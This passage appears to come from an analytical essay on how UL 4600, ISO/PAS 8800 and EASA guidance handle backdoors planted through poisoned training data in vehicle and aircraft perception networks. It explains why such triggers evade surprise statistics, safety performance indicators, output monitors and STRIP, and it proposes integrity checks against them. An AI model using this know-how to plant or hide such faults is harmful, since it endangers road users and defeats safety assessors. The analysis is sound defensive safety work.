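The scope statement covers most of the places where someone could plant a fault. Developers must consider the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including data used for machine learning. They must also consider defects in tools and in the functions that collect and process data. The lifecycle topics run from collecting design data and qualifying tools to updates and retirement. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit is incorrect data no matter who labelled it or why, so a safety case that followed these topics closely would have to discuss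 the possibility of such mislabelling.

The scope can also include suppliers. UL generally uses the word "item" rather than "system" or "product" because safety may depend on services and support processes outside the vehicle, which it treats as part of what the assessor examines. On a natural reading, this would include a contractor that labels training pictures or a company that provides a network's starting weights. The scope statement does not mention the supply chain, data poisoning or backdoors by name. It defines which subjects the standard covers, and the wording of individual prompts determines how thoroughly a developer must investigate them.

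UL 4600 covers security in less detail. It requires a Security Plan and includes some prompts on problems specific to autonomous vehicles, but otherwise leaves information security out of scope. It does cover physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, and "malicious physical acts" by people around the vehicle. The public parts of ISO/PAS 8800 contain no equivalent of the Security Plan.

The stop-sign attack falls on both sides of this boundary. Putting a sticker on a sign is a malicious physical act, which the safety case has to consider, but doctoring the training pictures months earlier is a breach of information security, which belongs mostly in the Security Plan. A developer could therefore write a thorough argument about vandalised signs, with tests on hundreds of stickers, and still say little about the possibility that someone trained the network to respond to one particular sticker.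 To cover that possibility, the developer would have to treat the Security Plan as evidence that the sticker tests are meaningful. Nothing in the scope statement prevents this, and according to UL's overview, developers can use other safety and security standards alongside UL 4600.

### The heavy tail

Since before UL 4600 existed, Koopman has argued that developers cannot establish safety by road testing alone. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) considered a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. He suggested that checking this target by road testing would require driving three to ten times that distance. The upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

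Even a billion miles of testing might not help much, depending on how the dangerous surprises are distributed. Koopman compared two hypothetical cases in which the vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are only 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs often enough for the developers to see and fix it. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. The first two rows of the table are Koopman's assumptions. The other rows follow from them if the surprises arrive independently, and the last row also assumes that every fix works.

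| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | practically none | about 990 |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | practically unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

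In the heavy-tailed world, a billion miles of driving and about a thousand successful repairs improve the vehicle by 1%. Koopman presented the heavy tail as a likely description of real roads, not an established one. His 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warns that such a distribution could keep a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from working.

Koopman has since become more pessimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that the number of edge cases is for practical purposes infinite, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop and then continue once the pedestrian has crossed. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data may contain plenty of signs, poles and people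 but too few of these combinations. Koopman doubts that anyone will solve the training problem in the foreseeable future. He considers it a more practical question whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, which he thinks is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### Counting surprises

Developers cannot find every unknown, but they can measure how often new ones appear. Koopman's blog post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) adapts this idea from conventional software. A team that tests a program every week and fixes the bugs it finds should see the weekly number of new bugs fall. When the number is low enough, the team releases the program, knowing some bugs remain.

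Koopman distinguishes bugs, where the developers knew what an automated vehicle should do but built it wrongly, from surprises, where they had missed something about the world or about what the vehicle needed to do. Raw data, such as the number of times a safety driver took over, mix the two, so someone has to investigate each incident to tell them apart, even when nothing bad happened.

Some surprises do not look dangerous. Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped when they could not handle a situation, avoiding a crash but getting in the way of emergency crews. They use the example to argue that the definitions of safety in UL 4600 and the two main ISO standards need updating. A developer who counted only near misses would not have recorded those stops as surprises.

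The decision to deploy then depends on how often surprises still occur in testing. A vehicle that still meets one every hour will probably do so after launch, while one that has met none in hundreds of thousands of hours is very unlikely to meet them hourly. Koopman also wants evidence that the vehicle usually recognises when something has gone wrong and responds safely, because the rate of surprises will probably never reach zero.

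After deployment, developers also need a way to learn from surprises. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) outlines an argument in which the developer watches for unusual situations and near misses, and responds before a similar case causes a loss. UL 4600 provides for this partly through safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the safety case still hold. *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy* (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020) describes how engineers respond when an indicator raises an alert. They look for the root cause, which may lie in the training data, and correct the vehicle design, the safety case and the risk estimate.

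### The Good–Turing estimate

Koopman's post mentions many mathematical models for this kind of forecast without choosing one. A simple candidate is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once, which statisticians call singletons:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ singletons ÷ all events seen

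This works because each recorded event can be treated as if it had come last. It would then have been a new type only if it was a singleton, meaning that no other event in the record shared its type. The share of singletons in the record is therefore the share of events that would have been new types if they had come last.

The algebra confirms this. Suppose each event is of type i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. In n events, the expected number of singletons is the sum over types of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that the nth event is of type i and none of the earlier events was, so the sum is the chance that the nth event is of a new type. The developer does not need to know how many types exist or how common each is.

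Suppose a developer's reviewers have sorted 40,000 unusual events from test drives into types, such as "cyclist carrying a ladder" or "traffic light hidden by a lorry", and 12 types have come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a type they have not seen is 12 ÷ 40,000 = 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. To allow for chance variation, the 12 can be treated as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare independent events. This gives a rough 95% range of 6 to 21 types seen once, or 0.015% to 0.05%.

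The same formula gives very different estimates for Koopman's two worlds. After a billion miles in the first, practically none of the 1,000 surprises are singletons, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be new is close to zero. In the second, heavy-tailed world, about 990 are singletons, and the estimate is about 99%. A developer who saw the second pattern would know that more driving and fixing was unlikely to help.

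The estimate depends on how the reviewers define a type. If they record "cyclist with a ladder at dusk" separately from "cyclist with a ladder at noon", the number of singletons rises even though nothing on the road has changed. The estimate also gives a harmless new type the same weight as a deadly one. A developer would need to set the categories in advance and estimate separately how much harm a new type is likely to do. With those precautions, the method is a reasonable way to quantify unknowns that arrive by chance.

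### When someone chooses the surprise

The calculation assumes that future events will follow the same pattern as past ones. Koopman allows for some change, since a rising surprise rate can mean that the world has changed and the ODD needs revising. An attacker violates the assumption more seriously by choosing when a particular surprise occurs.

Suppose the sign reader in the example has a planted fault whose trigger, a sticker, appears on ordinary roads once in a trillion events. The fault adds a trillionth to the true chance of a new type, too little to affect an estimate of 0.03%. The estimate is accurate for the test drives. After launch, the attacker puts the sticker on a stop sign that one car passes once a day. If the car passes 50 stop signs a day, 2% of its encounters with stop signs now involve the trigger. That would be about 67 times the reviewers' estimate if they had calculated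 their 0.03% from stop-sign encounters alone.

The estimate would not help the developer detect the attack once it began, either. If the reviewers recorded the first misreading as a new type, there would be 13 singletons in 40,001 events, and the estimate would rise from 0.03% to 0.0325%. After the second misreading, the type would no longer be a singleton, and the estimate would fall back to 0.03%. Misreadings at a hundred more junctions would not raise the estimate again, because Good–Turing measures how often new types appear and this type would no longer be new.

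A competent team would investigate before the estimate changed. Koopman gives the highest priority to surprises that can lead to safety-critical failures, and a car that drives through a stop sign would qualify. He defines an edge case as something missing from the training data or too rare in it, and argues that, unless equipment is defective, every mistake by the vehicle must involve one. A planted fault is a counterexample, because the network learned its response to the sticker from the training data. Investigators who followed the definition would probably treat the failure as an edge case, add pictures of stickered signs and retrain, without finding out who had altered the data or whether the network had a second trigger.

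The feedback process also needs time between the first incident and the next. Koopman, Kane and Black note that their argument would have to address correlated activation, in which several edge cases cause trouble at the same time. Koopman's later essay describes an accidental case, in which a power cut leaves many robotaxis in difficulty at once and overloads their remote support staff. An attacker can cause correlated activation deliberately by putting stickers on 200 signs in one night, and the developer would learn of the fault only when the accidents were already happening.

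Koopman sees remote staff as the industry's main answer to the heavy tail of rare events. The car handles most of the driving and requests help from a person when its confidence is low. He warns that this doesn't work if the car fails to detect that it needs help, since machine learning tends to be overconfident about edge cases. An attacker can make this worse by training the network to be highly confident whenever the sticker is in view.

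### A separate argument about access

The surprise rate is still useful, but the safety case should use it only for unknowns that arise by chance. If someone may have introduced an unknown deliberately, the safety case needs a separate claim that nobody tampered with the training, backed by evidence about who could have done so, just as an ISO/PAS 8800 assurance argument does. Most of that evidence fits under UL 4600's existing topics on training data, tool qualification and engineering data management, and in the Security Plan.

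This turns the question into one that people can investigate. Nobody can list every possible trigger, but a company can list the accounts that were able to change a dataset and check its records to see which ones did. It can also estimate how much a new precaution would reduce the risk. Suppose ten people can each change the training data alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging it during the project. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1%. If a second person must approve every change, a saboteur needs an accomplice. There are 45 possible pairs, so if people decided independently, the chance that at least one pair consisted of two saboteurs would be about 0.0045%, roughly 220 times lower.

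These numbers are invented, and the 220 is too optimistic even if we accept them. A saboteur might deceive the second person instead of recruiting them, especially if the altered pictures look normal. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password might bypass both people. If the chance of such an intrusion is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 0.1%, which is roughly a tenth of what it was without the precaution. The largest remaining source of risk is then the intrusion, which the approval rule does not cover.

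The access argument therefore also has unknown unknowns, such as a forgotten backup server or a contractor with more access rights than anyone realised. Finding few intrusions is weak evidence that there were no others, because intruders try to avoid discovery. Still, a company can search a finite set of computers and accounts, hire people to attack them, and close the routes they find. Each closed route lowers the chance that any fault gets in, whatever its trigger.

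The argument is weakest when an outside supplier trained the network. UL 4600 defines the item broadly, so an assessor has good grounds to ask how the supplier controlled its data and who could change the weights. If the supplier refuses to answer, the developer has a claim without evidence and should record it as such. The assessor could then decline to sign off the safety case. However, UL 4600 sets no requirements for the decision to release a product, so the developer could still put the vehicle on the road if no law or contract requires conformance.

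## Safety performance indicators and a fault that has not yet acted

UL 4600 requires developers to check the claims in a safety case against what happens once the vehicle is on the road, mainly by using safety performance indicators (SPIs). The standard had defined an SPI in general terms as a performance metric specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, object that this tempts people to use the term for metrics that have little to do with safety, such as how smoothly a car takes corners. Under their definition, an SPI needs a measured value, a threshold to compare it with, and a claim in the safety case that the comparison supports or falsifies. The 2023 edition of UL 4600 contains this definition.

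The rate at which a car's camera misses stop signs is an SPI if the safety case includes a claim about it, for example that the camera misses at most 0.5% of stop signs. A measured rate of 1% then falsifies the claim, and the developer has to find out what is wrong with the argument. Without such a claim, the 1% rate is not an SPI, because an acceptable rate depends on what the car's map and other sensors contribute.

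A violation does not have to stop a car, and a single car may be unable to detect it. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, one such incident proves little. The developer has to look at the whole fleet's history to see whether the incident is within the allowed rate or part of a trend.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn earlier. Koopman and Kane's example is the number of pedestrians that a single sensor channel fails to detect, since the car's other sensors may still detect them. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends that they use leading metrics to estimate the remaining risk, then correct those estimates as lagging results come in. With a planted fault, both kinds of indicator look normal until someone shows the system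 the trigger, so developers have no reason to correct their estimates.

### The argument behind the indicators

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, explain why SPIs should keep a vehicle safe in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They say the standard and the literature often leave this reasoning implicit. Their top-level claim is that a company's SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life, and it depends on three narrower claims.

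The company must define lagging indicators that cover every system-level incident, loss and near miss, and leading indicators that predict losses early enough for staff to react. The cars must then record violations and transmit them reliably, and staff must analyse each one promptly and find its root cause. The company must also respond in time. It can slow the cars, keep them out of certain areas or ground the whole fleet while engineers correct the software, the training data or the safety case.

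The argument for safety performance indicators assumes that low-level claims in a safety case usually fail before high-level ones. For example, if a camera misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects them, the company learns about a weakness without anyone getting hurt. Ratiu and colleagues expect low-level violations to be more frequent and less severe, because safety margins and backup mechanisms keep them from turning into accidents.

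They also point out that a violated SPI shows that its claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the SPI is satisfied. The indicator may miss some of the ways the claim can fail, and a safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. A sign reader with a planted fault can therefore satisfy every SPI even though the claim that it reads stop signs correctly is already false.

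Ratiu and colleagues list objections to their own argument, including that early warnings may not leave enough time and that the response may come too late. They propose detecting these problems with "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the other indicators work. One meta-SPI detects losses that no lower-level indicator preceded. Both a crash caused by a planted fault and one of the rare accidental surprises in Koopman's heavy tail could easily fit that description. Investigators would learn from the meta-SPI that their indicators had missed something, but not whether anyone had tampered with the network.

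Another meta-SPI checks whether violations continue after the company has responded. This could reveal that retraining had left a planted fault in place, but only when someone showed the trigger again. A third detects violations that recur before staff have finished analysing the earlier ones, in which case Ratiu and colleagues call for immediate contingency measures. This might happen if an attacker put stickers on 200 signs in one night.

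Much of this is still at the planning stage. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which introduces an EU-funded project on the subject, calls in-use safety assessment "conceptual, not yet operational".

### Two faults in one fleet

In an example with invented figures, a fleet drives 1,000,000 km a day, and an accidental fault makes its cars miss an object once every 10,000 km, or 100 times a day. Most of these misses do no harm. According to *The missing link* (2021), a perception error becomes dangerous in particular driving situations, and often only when it lasts for several frames. For example, a car might turn left after failing to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a crash, the fleet has a crash every ten days on average.

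Suppose the safety case claims at most one miss per 20,000 km. The developer should then see no more than about 50 misses a day, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 70. A count of 100 on the first day would clearly violate that claim. If the developer needs three days to find the cause and restrict the cars, there is about a 26% chance of a crash in the meantime, which is still much better than waiting for a crash before investigating.

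Suppose the fleet's sign reader also has a planted fault, which has produced no signal after 100 days and 100 million km. An attacker then puts the sticker on a stop sign that 200 of the cars pass every day, at all hours. If one in 20 cars that drive through the stop sign crashes, the first crash comes after 20 passes on average.

| | Accidental fault | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per day before the attack | about 100 | none |
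| Misses per crash, on average | 1,000 | 20 |
| Average time to the first crash | 10 days | 2.4 hours after the sticker goes up |
| Chance of a crash within a day | about 10% | practically 100% |

The first car to pass the sticker has a 5% chance of crashing, in which case the crash would be the first signal. An accidental miss has to coincide with a dangerous situation to cause a crash, but an attacker can choose the situation as well as the error, and can raise that chance by putting up the sticker just before heavy cross traffic.

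The example so far has relied on the developer learning about every miss, but a car usually has no record of something it failed to detect. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss this problem for a car detecting pedestrians at a crossing. During operation, the car cannot directly measure its probability of missing a pedestrian, so they suggest substitutes. One is disagreement between several networks, or between several runs of one network with parts switched off at random, which is treated as a sign of uncertainty. Others are conditions that affect perception, such as weather, time of day and speed.

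For the accidental fault, an imperfect substitute may be enough. If it picks up one miss in five, the developer gets 20 signals a day, twice the 10 that the claim would allow. The planted fault is harder to catch this way if the sabotaged network gives its wrong answer with high confidence. Several networks trained on the same doctored pictures may all give the same wrong answer, and the weather may be perfect. The cars could then drive through the stop sign 19 times without producing a signal and crash the twentieth time.

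### Confidence from uneventful driving

More recent work uses SPIs to adjust a developer's confidence in a claim while the system is running. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, the three are:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
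disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The demonstration uses a network that detects traffic cones in simulated roadworks. The network found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, which gives a belief of about 95.6% in the claim that it performs well enough. During simulated driving, a monitor groups the video into windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a failure if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Belief rises gradually with windows that contain no failures and drops immediately after any failure.

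If 1,000 clean windows follow the tests, they add 10,000 successes, and belief rises to 12,334 ÷ 12,442, or about 99.1%. This calculation leaves out the initial uncertainty that Herd and Heinemann add to allow for doubts about the test data. Like clean tests before launch, the result supports a claim about the network's ordinary performance, but not a claim that nobody tampered with the training.

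In Herd and Heinemann's simulation, belief drops when the network misses several cones, then slowly recovers as clean frames accumulate. After an attack, belief could recover in the same way once the cars had passed the sticker, even though nobody had repaired the network. Herd and Heinemann also suggest that, to avoid overreacting, a company could act only when a drop in confidence persists. This rule suits an indicator that fluctuates a lot, but a stop sign may be in a car's view for only a few seconds. A developer who adopted the rule would need an exception for serious violations, so that a single missed stop sign still led to an investigation.

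The monitor can count the cones the network missed because the simulator records where every cone is. On the road, the developer would need another way to find the missed cones. *CUBICS* (2026) identifies a separate limitation of existing runtime monitors, which typically report whether the system broke a constraint but do not estimate how likely it is to fail. Such an estimate would help mainly with accidental faults.

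### When sensors disagree

Disagreement between two sources of information could produce a signal even when the sabotaged network reports high confidence. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a car with several driving systems that check each other's planned paths and perception of the surroundings. It suggests using the resulting safety scores as input to SPIs. This is a research proposal. The clauses of UL 4600 that Ratiu and colleagues describe require developers to use SPIs but do not single out disagreement between sensors.

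For the stop sign, the second source could be a map. The indicator would show nothing unusual before the attack. Once the sticker was on the sign, the sign reader's output would conflict with the map every time a car passed, and the developer could start investigating before the first crash.

How much this helps depends on whether the developer counts disagreements across the whole fleet or at each junction. Suppose the fleet reports 1,000 ordinary disagreements a day, mostly because of roadworks and outdated maps. Another 200 from the attack would raise the total by a fifth, which might pass for normal variation. At a single junction, even three disagreements in a day would be unusual, and an alert set at that level would come about 22 minutes after the sticker went up. If the developer then immediately ordered the fleet to stop at that junction regardless of what the camera reports, the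 chance of a crash on the first day would fall from practically 100% to about 14%. If the developer spent two hours confirming the alert first, the chance would be about 64%.

These figures assume that the map is correct and that nobody has tampered with it as well. Two sources can also make the same mistake. In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) tested SPIs in a simulator with two driving systems running side by side. In one scene, both systems missed a bicycle. In another, the indicator for disagreement about the number of objects exceeded its threshold because one system had detected objects on the pavement. Selva Kumar reports both false alarms and missed hazards, and recommends tuning the thresholds better.

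Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, warn developers against assuming that different ways of perceiving the road fail independently. They also note that automated driving systems can make different choices that are all safe, so it is hard to decide when a difference matters. If two sources of information share training data, software or staff, one saboteur could put the same fault in both. A map from a separate supplier would be a better check on the sign reader than a second network trained on the same pictures.

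### Checks on data and models

Sensor disagreement can reveal a planted fault only after someone presents the trigger. An indicator that checks the training data or the model could reveal tampering months earlier. Koopman and Kane's definition allows such indicators, since a metric can concern the quality of a process or how well staff follow procedures. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) also allows an indicator's raw measurements to come from the development process, the vehicle or its surroundings.

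For example, a safety case could claim that nobody has changed the training pictures since the company approved them. To check this, the company calculates a cryptographic hash of each picture when approving it. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the file changes even slightly. The SPI would be the number of pictures whose hash no longer matches the original, with a threshold of zero.

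In the earlier example of 100 doctored pictures among 52,000, reviewers who checked a random sample could miss them all. A hash check would find every picture changed after approval, however subtle the change, but it would miss any that were doctored before they arrived, because the company would have calculated its hashes from the doctored files. An intruder who could replace both the pictures and the stored hashes would also go undetected, so the company should keep the hashes on a system that the people who handle the pictures cannot change.

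A company could check the training run by repeating it and comparing the two sets of weights. If the training is exactly repeatable, a mismatch would show that someone had replaced the weights or that the runs used different software or data. But if the attacker had tampered with the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, repeating the run with the same numbers would reproduce the sabotaged network. The company would need to take the random numbers from a source that the people running the training could not influence.

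Procedures can have indicators too. If two people must approve every change to the training data, the company can count the changes that only one person approved. One such change might be an honest mistake, but it would give investigators a name, a date and a file to look at before any accident happens.

These integrity indicators are proposals that follow from the definition of an SPI. None of the clauses Ratiu and colleagues describe requires a developer to check hashes, repeat training runs or count unapproved changes. UL 4600's Security Plan might include similar checks, but unless the developer links them to a claim in the safety case, the safety engineers may never learn that a check failed.

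Existing methods could provide the link. Fratrik and Nneji say that SPIs should show, among other things, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) derives indicators from "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and demonstrates the method on a system that assists drivers in construction zones. A developer could likewise start from the possibility that somebody altered the training data, and ask what measurement would reveal it.

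The developer could also estimate how often the checks detect sabotage by having a security team tamper with copies of the training data. If the checks caught 15 of 20 attempts, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. A real attacker might use a method the security team had not tried, so the detection rate for real attacks could be lower. The exercise would still give the safety case a measured detection rate for planted faults, which the developer cannot get by counting kilometres driven without incident.

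### Changes between model versions

According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to record which version of a component each piece of SPI data came from, and to consider whether a software update calls for different SPIs. The records let developers compare versions, but the clauses Ratiu and colleagues describe do not require them to check the records for unexplained changes.

A developer could run the old and new sign readers on the same stored pictures and ask engineers to explain any differences. If the engineers had only added pictures of tunnels to the training data, they would expect the network to read signs differently in tunnels. A change in how it reads stop signs in daylight would need another explanation. This check could reveal sabotage that took place between the two versions, but not a fault already planted in the old version, because both networks would have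 it.

Even a newly planted fault might not stand out, because the stored pictures would probably not contain the trigger. If routine retraining changes the answers on 1,000 to 2,000 of 200,000 stored pictures, a sabotaged update that changes 1,300 would look normal. Comparing the raw candidate detections that Wang and colleagues used might be more sensitive, but legitimate changes to the training data would also alter those detections.

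Old versions become much more useful after an attack. Once investigators have the stickered sign, they can show it to every network the company has released. If version 6 reads it correctly and version 7 reads it as a speed limit, the fault was probably introduced between the two, and the investigators can concentrate on the data, software and people that contributed to version 7.

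## EASA guidance: residual risk and the limits of safety risk mitigation

EASA fixes more of the safety argument in advance than UL 4600, which leaves developers to choose many of the claims in a safety case and the indicators that test them. EASA's 2024 Concept Paper sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval for a learned component. Many objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods EASA expects to accept.

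Aviation already has a way of dealing with faults that nobody can count. Engineers calculate how often hardware will fail, because parts break at random, but they don't usually calculate a failure rate for software. Instead, they follow a strict development process to keep mistakes out, and design the aircraft to limit the damage from any that get through. A planted fault is more like a software mistake than a broken part. But learned components are statistical, so EASA also wants applicants to estimate how often these components go wrong, and a planted fault can make that estimate misleading.

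Suppose a network finds the runway in camera images during landing, and a saboteur has trained it to report the runway too far to the left whenever a certain marking is visible on the ground.

### Safety risk mitigation

Two parts of the EASA guidance deal with what happens inside the network. Learning assurance covers the data and the training. Explainability is the ability to give people understandable and reliable information about how the system reaches its results. EASA accepts that applicants may find it impractical to meet every objective in these two areas, because they cannot always open the "AI black box" far enough. Safety risk mitigation adds a layer of protection against the residual risk this leaves.

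Under objective SRM-01, the applicant first plans the work for all the other objectives, then decides whether learning assurance and explainability are complete enough or whether the system needs an added layer of protection. The need is greater if the component has a critical function or more authority to act, and the applicant also considers relevant in-service experience. Objective SRM-02 requires the applicant to provide any protection it finds necessary. EASA suggests monitoring the network's output and handing over to a conventional backup, or letting the user switch the function off. The applicant must include this layer in its safety assessment and may have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the network.

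A conventional backup can work against planted faults even if nobody knows the trigger, but SRM-01 starts from gaps that the applicant can see. A company with doctored training data may believe that it has met every learning-assurance objective, because its records are complete and its network did well in tests. It could then reasonably conclude that it does not need the backup.

EASA also confines safety risk mitigation to gaps in explainability and learning assurance, in a note on page 132 of the Concept Paper. Applicants are not meant to use it to make up for incomplete work on the safety assessment, ethics or information security, where EASA deals with poisoning. The guidance on safety assessment contains the same restriction, so the note is unlikely to be a drafting error.

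EASA does not explain the restriction, but a good argument for it is that a monitor that catches accidental errors may miss deliberate ones. Suppose an applicant has weak control over its training data and puts the chance of sabotage at 1%. In tests, its monitor caught 95% of the network's wrong outputs, all of them accidental. Multiplying the 1% by the 5% that the monitor missed gives a 0.05% chance that a planted fault gets past both the data controls and the monitor. But a saboteur who knows how the monitor works may be able to make the network fail in a way the monitor does not detect, and the real chance would then be close to 1%.

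The note limits the credit an applicant can claim for a backup but does not change what the backup does in flight. If the network gets the runway's position wrong and the backup detects the error, the backup will take over whether the cause was fog or sabotage. An applicant could also list the monitor among its security measures, but would then have to show that the monitor works against poisoning, which is harder than showing that it works against fog.

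The restriction still leaves a gap, because an applicant can do all its security work and be sabotaged, and neither SRM-01 nor SRM-02 requires it to design the backup for that case. EASA partly fills this gap in its security chapter, which says systems should be resilient and fail "safely and securely" under new and unforeseen attacks. This is the closest the Concept Paper comes to a requirement about unknown planted faults. But it appears in the introductory text, with no objective number or means of compliance, so an applicant has little guidance on how much resilience is enough.

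### The security objectives

Objective IS-01 requires the applicant to identify security risks that affect safety, for both the system and its data sets. EASA suggests considering three types of attack: evasion, which uses adversarial examples; poisoning, which uses altered data; and "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker sends the model carefully designed inputs and studies its outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack.

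The applicant must then document how it will deal with these risks (IS-02) and show that its measures reduce them to an acceptable level (IS-03). For IS-02, EASA refers applicants to a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which lists security controls specific to machine learning. EASA points out that some of these controls overlap with learning assurance. For example, checking where each picture came from would help with both accidental and deliberate errors.

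The EASA guidance therefore explicitly covers poisoning, while the public parts of ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600's scope statement do not. IS-01 applies to the data sets as well as the finished system, so an applicant that protected only the aircraft's onboard computer would not have met the objective.

IS-03 is the most difficult of the three. A company can test its access controls by hiring people to try to break in, but showing that a delivered network contains no planted fault is much harder. EASA acknowledges that machine learning security is still being studied and that no commonly recognised measure "proved to be effective in all cases". It expects the protection of a learned component to degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology.

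Planted faults can also become easier to detect as scanners improve. A network that passes today's scanners may fail a better one in three years, even though its weights have not changed. Applicants could therefore keep the weights and training data of every approved version and scan them again when new methods appear. The Concept Paper does not call for repeated scans, but they would be a sensible response to its warning.

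### Aviation's security rules

The Concept Paper is not binding, but some of the security rules it refers to are. EASA names two information security regulations, together known as Part-IS, that apply to approved aviation organisations. Delegated Regulation 2022/1645, which covers companies that design and build aircraft, has applied since 16 October 2025. Implementing Regulation 2023/203, which covers airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services among others, followed in 2026. In EASA's view, organisations that use machine learning will have to manage security during design, production and operation to comply with these regulations. It gives "data poisoning in development" as an example of a threat.

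Part-IS gives the prevention of planted faults a firmer legal basis than the rest of EASA's AI guidance has. However, it covers how an organisation manages its risks and does not set a test that a particular network must pass. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) amended the guidance on the rules for design and production organisations.

In provision ORG-02 of the Concept Paper, EASA asks organisations to prepare for Part-IS by continuously assessing security risks. Its suggested scenarios include unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test data. An intruder who alters pictures fits this description. An employee who labels pictures could sabotage them without leaving a trace of unauthorised access, because the company gave that person permission to change them, and a company that looked only for break-ins would miss it.

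Another provision, ORG-05, could help after a fault has got in. It calls for a process through which suppliers, users and other outsiders can report vulnerabilities, such as a break-in at a labelling company. As with cars, the manufacturer would need data records to act on such a report. EASA lists keeping these records and supervising design suppliers among the processes that a design organisation may have to adapt.

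For the aircraft itself, EASA applies AMC 20-42, its existing guidance on assessing security risks to airworthiness, adapted to machine learning. The rules behind it concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on the ground or on board. Hacking a training server fits that description, but painting the marking beside a runway that completes the attack does not, because it isn't electronic. An applicant that followed the phrase literally could treat the hacking as a security risk and the marking as an ordinary feature of the landscape. IS-01 should prevent this, because it explicitly covers threats that machine learning introduces.

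Aviation therefore separates safety from security much as the car industry does, but connects the two more closely. EASA puts the safety and security assessments in the same block of its guidance, "trustworthiness analysis", and always requires both. The link from security back to safety is the weak point. If the applicant cannot show that it kept saboteurs out, the Concept Paper does not let it use safety risk mitigation to compensate, but gives no other way to account for the remaining risk in the safety assessment.

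### STRIP

EASA names one technique, STRIP, for checking a network for poisoning. It says applicants could use STRIP to verify robustness "before the model enters into service". Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced the technique in *STRIP* (2019) for a different purpose, detecting triggers in the inputs of a network already in use.

To detect planted faults, STRIP blends each incoming picture with many clean ones and measures how uncertain the network is about the results. If a picture of a stop sign is blended with other pictures, a network without a planted fault usually becomes uncertain, in ways that vary with the picture added. If the incoming picture contains a trigger, a sabotaged network may give the attacker's chosen answer every time, because the trigger still shows through and outweighs everything else in the blend.

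The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the network gives class i the probability pᵢ, the entropy of its answer is:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

If a network assigns equal probability to eight classes, the entropy of its output is 3 bits. If it assigns 99% to one class and the remaining 1% to another, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blended copies and raises an alarm if the average is unusually low. The defender runs the method on clean pictures and sets the threshold so that, for instance, 1% of them cause a false alarm.

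Gao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and German traffic signs. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, it missed fewer than 1% of the inputs with a trigger. On the photographs and traffic signs, they also reported results with no false alarms and no misses. The results are excellent, but the researchers had planted the faults themselves, so they could supply pictures with the trigger.

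An applicant checking a network before it enters service normally has no pictures that contain the trigger. Suppose the applicant runs STRIP on 100,000 ordinary pictures of runways, with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. STRIP will raise about 1,000 alarms whether or not the network has been sabotaged. If one picture in a billion contains the trigger, there is a 0.01% chance that the test set includes one. Because STRIP examines inputs, it has the same problem as any other test that depends on encountering the trigger.

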